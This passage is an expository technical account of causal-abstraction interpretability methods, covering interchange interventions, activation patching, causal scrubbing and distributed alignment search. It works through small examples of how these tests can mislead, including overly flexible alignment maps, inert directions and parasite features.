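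If the network passes the test for every combination of inputs and variables, Lorenz and Tull call the relation between the network and the description an interchange abstraction. They show that this is constructive abstraction restricted to activations that some input can produce. Full constructive abstraction also covers activations that no input produces, such as h = −5 in the AND-first network. The restriction is reasonable if we want to explain what the network does on a given set of inputs, but it becomes a limitation when new inputs produce new activations.

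In practice, a perfect IIA can establish less than this, because it compares only final outputs. In an Alignment Forum post, Erik Jenner and his coauthors note that a perfect score establishes a valid abstraction if the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, but may not if it has several. Their extreme case is a network and an algorithm that both give the same constant output for every input. The algorithm can then contain any steps, including ones the network never carries out, and every swap still succeeds.

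Swapping one variable at a time can also miss a wrong description. For example, a network might store a copy of its answer in each of three neurons and output the majority. A description could say that the output comes straight from the inputs and that the three variables matching these neurons have no effect. Swapping any one neuron leaves the output unchanged, as this description predicts, because the other two still form a majority. Swapping two together can change the output, which refutes the description. Jenner and his coauthors built a five-node example of the same problem and concluded that tests should allow several simultaneous swaps.

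Testing every possible swap quickly becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues did so for their hand-built network for comparing pairs of shapes, which has only 81 possible inputs. Testing each of the two intermediate variables alone took 81² = 6,561 swaps, and swapping both, each from its own source, took 81³ = 531,441. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a language model, so a score of 100% covers only the sampled swaps.

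Jenner has also proposed an alternative that compares each step of the network with the matching step of the algorithm, instead of only the final outputs. It rejects descriptions that include invented steps, but it often accepts a description that mentions only one of two duplicate circuits.

### The 2021 experiment

Interchange interventions date from 2020. In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* used them to study how trained networks reason about pairs of sentences. The network had to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in ways that are hard even for people. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

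The high-level model solves the task by comparing matching phrases. It computes the relation between the two subjects, the relation between the two objects, and so on, then combines these step by step into a relation between the whole sentences. In the example about bakers, the objects are the same. If we replace their relation with the one between "book" and "chair", which are unrelated, the algorithm predicts "neutral" instead of "contradiction", because what bakers do with bread doesn't determine what angry bakers do with something else.

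The experimenters trained BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentences in both directions and started from random weights. Both got more than 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples BERT scored 88.50% and the BiLSTM 46.32%. The experimenters wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm.

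For each of the algorithm's 14 intermediate variables, the experimenters made a simplified high-level model that kept only that variable, and tried a range of sites in the network. At each site, they ran a million swaps, covering all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and using only examples the network answered correctly. For BERT, testing one variable in one layer took 1.15 hours on average.

Rather than report an IIA, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions, so that the algorithm describes the network exactly on that set. They also required the set to contain at least one informative pair. Without this requirement, a useless neuron could do well. In the three-bit example, it would pass every swap among the six inputs in which o1 and o2 are not both true. One informative pair is still a weak requirement, because the other swaps in the set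 may all be ones that should change nothing.

For almost all of the variables, the algorithm described BERT on a substantial part of the 1,000 examples and the BiLSTM on a much smaller part. The BiLSTM's wrong answers can't directly account for this gap, since the experimenters had removed them. The result suggests that BERT computed and used some of the algorithm's intermediate relations, but only on some of its inputs.

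The same experiment compared swaps with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a variable from the activations. Probes found the relation between the two objects at nearly every site, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. To show that a network can contain information it doesn't use, the paper builds one that adds three digits, with one neuron for the sum of the first two, one for the third and one for the total. Only the total feeds into the output. A probe reads the sum of the first two digits perfectly, but if we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and give that neuron its value from 4, 5, 6, the output stays at 6 instead of becoming 12.

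### Activation patching

Many researchers swap activations without having an algorithm in mind, and call this activation patching. According to Geiger and colleagues, the term usually refers to the same operation on the network as an interchange intervention, but some authors also use it for setting activations to zero or adding noise. The main difference is that, with no high-level model to predict the output, researchers measure how far the output moves from the base's answer towards the source's. If it moves all the way, the site carries the whole effect of changing the input, and if it doesn't move, the site carries none of it for that pair. In the hand-worked example, patching g2 in the OR-first network moves the output from 0 all the way to 1. This shows that g2 matters, but not whether it holds o1 AND o2, o2 OR o3 or something else. Patching is therefore useful for finding candidate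 sites, and a failed patch means only that the component had little influence.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts from an algorithm and uses it to choose swaps that should leave the output unchanged. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a network specifies which activations can be replaced without changing its behaviour. If a site supposedly holds the variable *a*, we can replace its activation with one from any other input that has the same value of *a*. We can replace the parts that supposedly don't matter with activations from any input. We make these replacements throughout the network, and the hypothesis fails to the extent that performance drops. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

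Scrubbing would also reject the claim that g1 holds a in the OR-first network. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both have a = 0, so if the claim were true, copying g1 from the second into the first would leave the output unchanged. Instead, it changes the output from 0 to 1. If a hypothesis claims that a useless neuron holds a, replacing that neuron's value never changes the output. Scrubbing still rejects the hypothesis, because the hypothesis treats the neurons that compute the answer as irrelevant, and replacing their values at random disrupts the output.

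Neither test is stricter than the other in every case. Jenner and his coauthors point out that scrubbing accepts an explanation in which every step keeps all of its inputs, because this allows no replacements that could change the output. Scrubbing also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas IIA checks each swap separately. On the other hand, scrubbing treats each path through the network as separate, even where paths share a component. It can therefore combine activations from more inputs than ordinary swaps can, and may expose errors that they miss. The computation needed for one such output can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

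## How are the algorithm's variables found inside the network?

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must choose which activations to swap, but in a large network they don't know in advance which ones hold a given variable. The first studies tried groups of neurons one after another. A layer in BERT has 768 neurons and therefore 2⁷⁶⁸ possible groups, so researchers could try only a few of them.

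### From neurons to directions

A longer search might not have helped, because the right group of neurons may not exist. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for giving each variable its own neurons. The next layer computes weighted sums of activations, so it can use a variable spread across many neurons as easily as one stored in a single neuron. Many researchers also expect a layer to represent more variables than it has neurons, in which case the variables can't all have their own neurons.

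The activations of d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A weighted sum of the activations corresponds to a direction in this space, and a variable may lie along a direction between the axes. A variable that needs more than one number can lie in a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* compared searching over groups of neurons with searching over learned subspaces in small trained networks, using the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects and the same high-level model. Learned subspaces in the first layer reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60 and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 0.73. A researcher who searched only neurons would therefore have wrongly rejected the high-level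 model.

### Distributed alignment search

The method that found these subspaces is distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows are d perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying an activation vector h by R gives its coordinates along those directions, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ restores the original vector. The researcher reserves the first k coordinates for the variable. If h_b and h_s are the activations at the site on the base and source inputs, the swap produces

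> h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h_b + P R h_s]

where I is the identity matrix and P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. In words, we rotate both vectors, copy k coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate back. If R is the identity, this is an ordinary swap of the first k neurons.

To learn R, we need a quantity that improves gradually. IIA changes only when an output flips, so DAS minimizes the cross-entropy loss instead:

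> L(R) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y* | b, site ← h_new)

Here y* is the output that the high-level model predicts after the matching swap, and p is the probability the network assigns to it. Gradient descent adjusts R to raise this probability over n training pairs. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only which part of the activation is swapped. The researcher still has to choose the site and k, and usually repeats the search for many layers and positions.

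For a layer of 4,096 numbers, R has 16.8 million entries, which is enough to fit peculiarities of the training pairs. The score must therefore be measured on pairs that the search didn't use. The paper that introduced DAS reports the best IIA from three runs, measured on the training pairs, so its scores are probably somewhat too high. Later benchmarks are stricter. For example, *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has a private test set, which for indirect object identification includes names and objects that aren't in the public data.

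### A worked example in two dimensions

*Finding Alignments* uses a 20-degree rotation, like the one in the earlier two-bit example, in a network that computes p AND q. The network's two neurons hold h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. The high-level model first copies p and q into two separate variables, and we want to find the copy of p inside the network.

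Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. The neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying p from the source should make the output true. If we copy only h1, the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the output stays false.

This time we rotate before copying. The new coordinates are y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which are (0, 1) on the base and (1, 1) on the source. Copying y1 from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the output becomes true.

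DAS has to discover this rotation without knowing how the network stores its inputs. In two dimensions, it only has to choose one angle. Working through all 16 pairs of inputs gives these results for different choices:

| What the swap copies | Sum for the pair above | IIA on all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron (0°) | 1.54 | 93.75% |
| Direction at 20° | 1.88 | 100% |
| Direction at 32.5° | 1.95 | 87.5% |
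| Both neurons | 1.88 | 75% |

Every angle between about 14° and 23° also scores 100%, so a perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly, even when the test covers every possible pair.

A perfect score can also leave it unclear what the subspace represents. *Finding Alignments* used DAS on a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A subspace for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation, learned inside that subspace, isolated the identity of one of the words with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had stored the identities of both words and represented the relation between them only implicitly. The same check on the networks that compare pairs of objects scored about 0.50, so their subspace seemed to represent equality itself.

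### Variants of the search

DAS fixes the size of the subspace before training, so a thorough search at a site with 1,024 dimensions would mean training 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and copies that fraction of it from the source. For a variable that occupies the coordinates up to a learned boundary b, coordinate j has a weight of about sigmoid((b − j)/β), where sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With b = 64 and β = 4, coordinate 60 has weight 0.73 and coordinate 68 has weight 0.27. Training gradually lowers β, and at β = 0.4 these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final test, the method rounds all weights to 0 or 1.

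*Interpretability at Scale* used this to compare four algorithms for Alpaca's price-range task, all of which solve it perfectly. Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights, answered 85% of the questions correctly. The two algorithms that compare the amount with one or both limits reached an IIA of 0.85 or higher. The other two, one that measures the distance from the middle of the range and one that stores the range as a single variable, peaked at about 0.72, while a random rotation scored roughly 0.60.

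Another problem is that a subspace may carry more than the variable we want. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for this, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose we find a subspace that we think encodes a city's continent, and copy its value from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, the Isolate score is the share that leave other attributes alone, and the benchmark averages the two. Copying the whole activation vector can score high on Cause but fails on Isolate, so its average is near 50%.

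If plain DAS trains only on pairs that ask about continents, it can learn a subspace that changes the language along with the continent. Multi-task DAS trains the subspace to change the continent and leave the language unchanged. On Llama2-7B, it did better on RAVEL than every other method tested, including sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

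In text, the position of the variable also changes from one prompt to the next. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the word positions and construct the subspace for a given concept. The method had the best score on RAVEL for Llama3-8B when it came out. A search this powerful might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there, so Sun and colleagues added restrictions meant to prevent this.

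### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with simpler methods that select from a fixed set of single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse-autoencoder features. These methods all used the same training procedure to make their selections, which makes them easy to compare.

One variable in the benchmark is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If the correct option is second in the source, copying this variable should make the model name the letter of the base's second option. Another variable is the carry in addition. The ones digits carry a 1 in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

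| Method | Option position, Gemma 2 | Continent, Gemma 2 | Carry, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

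DAS did best overall, as expected, since it builds its directions to pass this kind of test. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, although the features are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix.

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma models' carry scores as no better than chance. They suggest that the models may not compute a carry at all, or may store it in a way that no set of directions captures. The search could also have failed, and a low score is consistent with all three explanations.

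In a follow-up competition, one team submitted two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the simpler method raised the best-layer score in Llama 3.1 from 64 to 79 for a city's country and from 83 to 89 for its continent. For the carry, it scored 65, the same as DAS. They warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves, so part of the gain may not come from the model under study.

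A method from November 2026, *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, removes the need for a complete algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which should result from a swap, and the network's own probabilities supply the training target. With the same data and training budget, the method performs about as well as DAS on the multiple-choice position task but worse on RAVEL. Its advantage is in reproducing the network's mistakes. In 111 pairs of school science questions where Gemma 2 answered the source question wrongly, swaps reproduced the wrong answer in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% when training used the correct answers as targets. The network's own probabilities are therefore the better target if the aim is to describe what the network does, including its mistakes.

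Another weakness of high scores is that swapping one direction can have a larger effect than copying both neurons. In the 32.5° row of the worked example, the swap raises the sum to 1.95, while copying both neurons raises it only to 1.88. The swap leaves out the direction at right angles, which would lower the sum by 0.07. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, whenever a part has a larger effect than the whole, the remainder has an opposing effect. Cross-entropy favors such directions because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the predicted answer.

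On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of copying the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced the cross-entropy loss used to train DAS with a squared error whose target is the effect of changing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess over whole-vector copying at the last state before the output. The size of a learned effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated a variable more cleanly than another method.

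### Building a known mechanism into a network

Testing a search method is easier on a network whose mechanism we already know. Interchange intervention training produces such a network by keeping the alignment fixed and changing the network's weights, the reverse of what DAS does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* runs a swap, compares the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If this loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment.

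The paper's smallest example is another AND network, with h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q. It outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1. The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly, but its output matches the algorithm's on only 81.25% of swaps. For instance, if we take h1 from the input (1, 0) and h2 from (0, 1), the algorithm predicts "true" because p and q are now both 1. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". No ordinary input produces this combination, so ordinary training would never correct the error. One training step on this combination raises both neurons and the output slightly. After that step, every swap succeeds and the four ordinary answers are unchanged.

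The same procedure works on larger networks. In experiments with images, navigation commands and sentence pairs, networks trained this way matched their target algorithms more closely and generalized better to new combinations of familiar elements than networks trained with extra labels or data derived from the same algorithms.

Researchers can then hide the alignment from a search method and see whether the method finds the site where training put the variable. A search that returns a different site may also be right, because the training doesn't stop the network from keeping a copy of the variable somewhere else.

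Mueller and colleagues made a related check with a model they had trained to solve indirect object identification through a known circuit. They used each search method to rank the connections by importance and measured how often a connection in the circuit ranked above one outside it. The best method scored 81%. Patching every connection separately scored 28%, worse than the 44% for a random ranking, although it had been among the best methods on the same task in GPT-2 small. They suggest that using fewer examples and testing connections one at a time may have lowered its score. This failure would have been hard to notice without a known circuit.

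### When do learned blocks keep their meaning?

DAS identifies a subspace but not the coordinates inside it. Rotating the k chosen directions within that subspace doesn't change the result of any swap, because a swap copies all k coordinates together. Two searches can therefore return different coordinates for the same variable, whether they are run on the same network or on two separately trained ones.

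In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which changes of coordinates preserve constructive abstractions in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. A change preserves every such abstraction if it recodes each block separately and reversibly, then at most reorders the coordinates, and the alignment is updated to match. Any other reversible change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

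For example, let x1 and x2 be two bits, each its own block, and replace them with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. We can still recover both bits, but x1 now depends on both coordinates. Forcing x1 to 0 means copying y2 into y1, so the value we write to y1 depends on the input. The earlier network that stored h + 10t in place of h has the same problem if t counts as a separate block, because the value that represents h = 0 depends on t.

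A change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the first variable is x1 XOR x2 and the second is x3 XOR x4. Replacing x1 with x1 XOR x3 and x2 with x2 XOR x3 mixes the blocks, but x3 cancels out of the first variable and the second is unchanged.

The theorem applies only when both models are deterministic, the abstraction is exact, and interventions set whole blocks to fixed values. It also takes the blocks and their meanings as given, so we can't use it to check whether a subspace found by DAS holds the right variable.

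Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, trained on artificial data with known factors. They changed one factor by editing a block in a reference network, then translated the edit into the coordinates of four other networks. After the edit, these networks' outputs had a normalized squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. Six more networks were excluded because they reconstructed the data too poorly.

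## Can a network pass the test without computing that way?

A network can pass an interchange intervention test without carrying out the algorithm. DAS and its variants search for a swap that produces the predicted outputs, and that swap may exist for reasons unrelated to how the network normally reaches its answers.

### Maps that contain the answers

DAS considers only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible alignment map. Researchers have reasons to want more flexible maps, because networks don't seem to store every quantity along a straight direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow every invertible map, any algorithm counts as a description of any network that meets five conditions:

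- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All texts and all digital images meet this condition.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
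- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in a model with a very large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every word. The theorem covers only interventions whose replacement values come from actual runs, so it still applies when artificial values are excluded.

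The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. Suppose a layer holds copies of o1, o2 and o3, and the network computes y from them in one step, without ever computing a = o1 AND o2. We number the eight inputs in the order of the first truth table, so (1, 0, 0) is input 5 and (1, 1, 0) is input 7. The map turns the layer's three activations into three new coordinates, each equal to the input's number, so input 5 becomes (5, 5, 5) and input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7). We declare that the first coordinate holds a, which seems reasonable because the input's number determines a.

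If we copy the first coordinate from input 7 into input 5, we get (7, 5, 5). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm predicts an output of 1, because a is 1 on the source, input 7. So we choose activations that make the network output 1, such as (1.01, 1, 0), which are close to those of input 7.

There are 56 of these mixed codes, and each needs its own activations to keep the map invertible. We can always find them, because a tiny change to the activations leaves the output the same. The network still doesn't compute *a*, but every swap now gives the predicted output because the map works as a lookup table containing the right answer for each mixed code.

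The general proof works the same way with infinitely many inputs. A coordinate can take uncountably many values, so there are always enough to give each input its own code and each mixed code its own activations. The map returns the activations from the network's ordinary runs unchanged, so it can't correct those runs, which is why the theorem requires a network that solves the task. But most tests use two different inputs, so even a network that can't do the task might pass nearly all of them.

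### Untrained networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of alignment map: the identity, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear and become more flexible with more layers. One experiment used indirect object identification and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the names appear in the order A, B, B, so the answer is A. If the third name were Juana, the order would be A, B, A and the answer would be B. The variable records which of the two orders the sentence has.

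They looked for this variable in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies from different stages of training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. With a reversible network as the alignment map, swaps in the middle layer reached an IIA of 100% in models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. After training, only the two larger models can do the task, but the search also succeeded to a lesser degree in the two smaller ones.

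In the largest model, the result depended on how flexible the map was. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and a rotation came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The rotation's score therefore followed the model's ability much more closely than the flexible map's did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The rotation also scored higher than the model's own accuracy at some points, so it too may have learned part of the task.

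A second experiment used the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. A small network with random weights reached an IIA of more than 80% with the most flexible map. In trained networks, the results of the two comparisons were easy to find with rotations in the first layer but much harder to find in the third. With a non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the comparisons become harder to access in later layers, while one using the non-linear map would find no difference.

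The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. In the same experiment, the search failed to find one for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer from it. IIA stayed at about 50% for all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contain enough information to identify the first object, but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

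Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the network and its activations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Their learned maps did work on swaps held back from training, and they can't fully explain why. The maps failed on test sentences with new names.

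Researchers who train probes have long had the same problem. A powerful probe can find a variable in almost any activations by learning to compute it, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Proposed remedies include measuring how well the probe can memorize arbitrary labels and reporting its complexity along with its accuracy. Both also apply to alignment maps. If an eight-layer map scores 100% IIA even on random weights, its perfect score on the trained network means little, and a high score from a rotation that fails on random weights is much better evidence.

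### A direction that is half inert

A rotation is too simple to contain a table of answers, but a test that uses one can still give a misleading result. A swap along a single direction works only if the direction distinguishes the source from the base and moving the activations along it can change the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that a direction can get one of these properties from each of two unrelated directions.

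For example, suppose a network's input x is either 1 or −1. It has three neurons, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. The output always equals x, and the network computes it through h3. h1 does not affect the output. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is 0 on every input. The swap in the third row of the table uses the diagonal direction halfway between h1 and h2.

| State | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
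|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Base after copying both h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The source and base differ by 2 in h1 and by 0 in h2. The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is 1 in each neuron, so the swap raises both by 1. Raising h1 doesn't affect the output, but raising h2 changes it from −1 to 1. The opposite swap works too, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100% as the location of x. But neither swap changes h3, which actually carries x to the output. Copying both h1 and h2 in full doesn't change the output.

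The paper used DAS to find such a direction in GPT-2 small. Each layer of this model contains attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. The direction was in one of the MLPs and seemed to hold the position of a name in the IOI task, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the model's performance on the task.

MLPs are prone to this problem because they have many more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and adds its result to a running vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. The paper argues that a misleading direction probably exists in every MLP that lies between two components that communicate. The running vector seems less prone to the problem. DAS also found a direction for the name's position there, and experiments on the mechanism confirmed that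 the model uses it.

The same effect can explain why editing a fact often works even in layers that don't seem to store it. For example, a small change to one layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, which can work by activating a normally inactive pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

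Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that a direction can be a true representation even if part of it has no effect, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a network has two neurons, h1 = x and h2 = x, and outputs h2. The variable x lies along the diagonal between the two neurons, even though half of any movement along this diagonal is a change in h1, which has no effect on the output.

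This objection seems right, since finding an inert part doesn't show that a direction is illusory. But in the first network h2 is always 0 on ordinary inputs and only the swap activates it, while in the second it changes with x. So we should check whether the part of the direction that affects the output also varies with the variable in ordinary runs.

Someone could still argue that the first network uses the diagonal. The diagonal always pushes the output towards x, and the perpendicular direction, which runs between h1 and −h2, always pushes it back by the same amount. On this view, the network has two real causes that cancel out, and the swap changes one of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* finds this reading implausible as a general account, since nearly every MLP would then contain pairs of causes that cancel perfectly. Experiments can't fully settle the disagreement,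 because it is partly about what should count as a cause.

### Parasite features

A swap can also connect two unrelated directions in the network, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. The alignment map joins them, so the property seems to control the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

They introduce the idea by imagining a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. No other part of the model uses the new neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then consider swapping activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the number of the verb. Copying from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" pushes the model towards "are", as if it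 used gender to choose between singular and plural. In real models, the effect doesn't require an added neuron, because they already distinguish gender to choose pronouns.

A linear map that isn't a rotation makes such connections much easier. If we swap one coordinate, the new activations are

> h_new = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The swap measures how far they differ along the reading direction r, and moves the base by that amount along the writing direction w. Under a rotation, r and w are the same. Under a general linear map they can differ, provided that r · w = 1. The swap can then read gender, write mostly to the direction that controls the verb, and amplify the difference along the way.

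Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if three conditions hold. First, some direction must steer the output, so that moving far enough along it gives one answer and moving far enough the opposite way gives the other. Second, some direction must separate inputs that have the property from inputs that lack it. Third, some amplification must be large enough that every swap between the two groups changes the output, but small enough that no swap within a group does.

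The last condition is often easy to meet. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, the groups are at least 2 apart along the separating direction, and inputs in the same group differ by at most 0.2. Suppose also that ordinary activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5 along the steering direction, and the output changes only beyond 3 or −3. If we amplify by a factor of 2, a swap between the groups moves the activation by at least 4, which takes even −0.5 to 3.5. A swap within a group moves it by at most 0.4, which is too little to change the output. Any factor between 1.75 and 12.5 would work.

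A rotation can't amplify, so it needs the groups to be much farther apart. In this example, it is certain to work only if they are more than 7 apart. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also create parasite features under stricter conditions of this kind, so a rotation lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

#### Gender and verb number

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two. They trained the map on Pythia-1B, with 400 pairs of sentences, to make feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular ones. On 50 held-out pairs, swaps using this map had a strong effect across many layers, while swaps using plain rotations had a weaker effect.

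The same experiment on two other models gave mixed results. The study measured how much a swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb form over the other one. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied these odds by about 17, and a rotation, as in ordinary DAS, by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied them by about 12, so ordinary DAS made gender appear to control the verb's number about as strongly as the more flexible map did. The study does not explain why GPT-2 Medium differs.

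In another test, they linked the topic of a review to its sentiment. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They trained the map so that copying from a sentence about food into one about entertainment would push the judgement towards "negative", although both sentences were favourable. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. But swaps between two sentences on the same topic, which should have changed nothing, also shifted the judgement. Scoring those pairs separately would have exposed the problem.

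#### The carry in addition

That parasite feature is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that a model chooses verbs by gender. The carry in two-digit addition is a more realistic case because it is one of the variables in the *MIB* benchmark. Ordinary DAS had only limited success with it there in Llama 3.1.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that their map made the swaps work well. On its own, this result would suggest that they had found a variable that rotations had missed.

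They then trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10 when the carry changed. If that number is 3, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88 instead of 81. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible way of adding two numbers contains a variable that takes 3 off the answer when the ones digits don't carry, so the same method's success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model computes a carry.

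The layout of the activations also pointed to a parasite feature. The study moved test inputs to points across the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. All the ordinary inputs lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. The study repeated this with subject number in subject–verb agreement, a variable that models do use. In that case, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

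Finally, the study removed the two coordinates from the activations, which lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions instead left accuracy at an average of 99.12% (±0.13 points) over ten trials. The coordinates found by the search may therefore matter very slightly, but the model can add almost as accurately without them.

A small drop doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the coordinates, because language models can compensate for missing parts, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. These results also don't show that Llama 3.1 computes no carry, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't claim this. The model may store a carry non-linearly or in another place.

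The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, a term the study doesn't define precisely. We know enough grammar to judge this for gender and verb number. In addition problems, the carry affects the tens digit, so we can't tell from the meaning of the two directions whether the model connects them. The case for a parasite feature in addition therefore depends on the other evidence, and the arbitrary numbers from 1 to 9 are the most convincing part of it.

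### Activations that no input produces

In the three-neuron example, the swap set h2 to 1, although h2 is 0 on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent and examine how common and serious they are.

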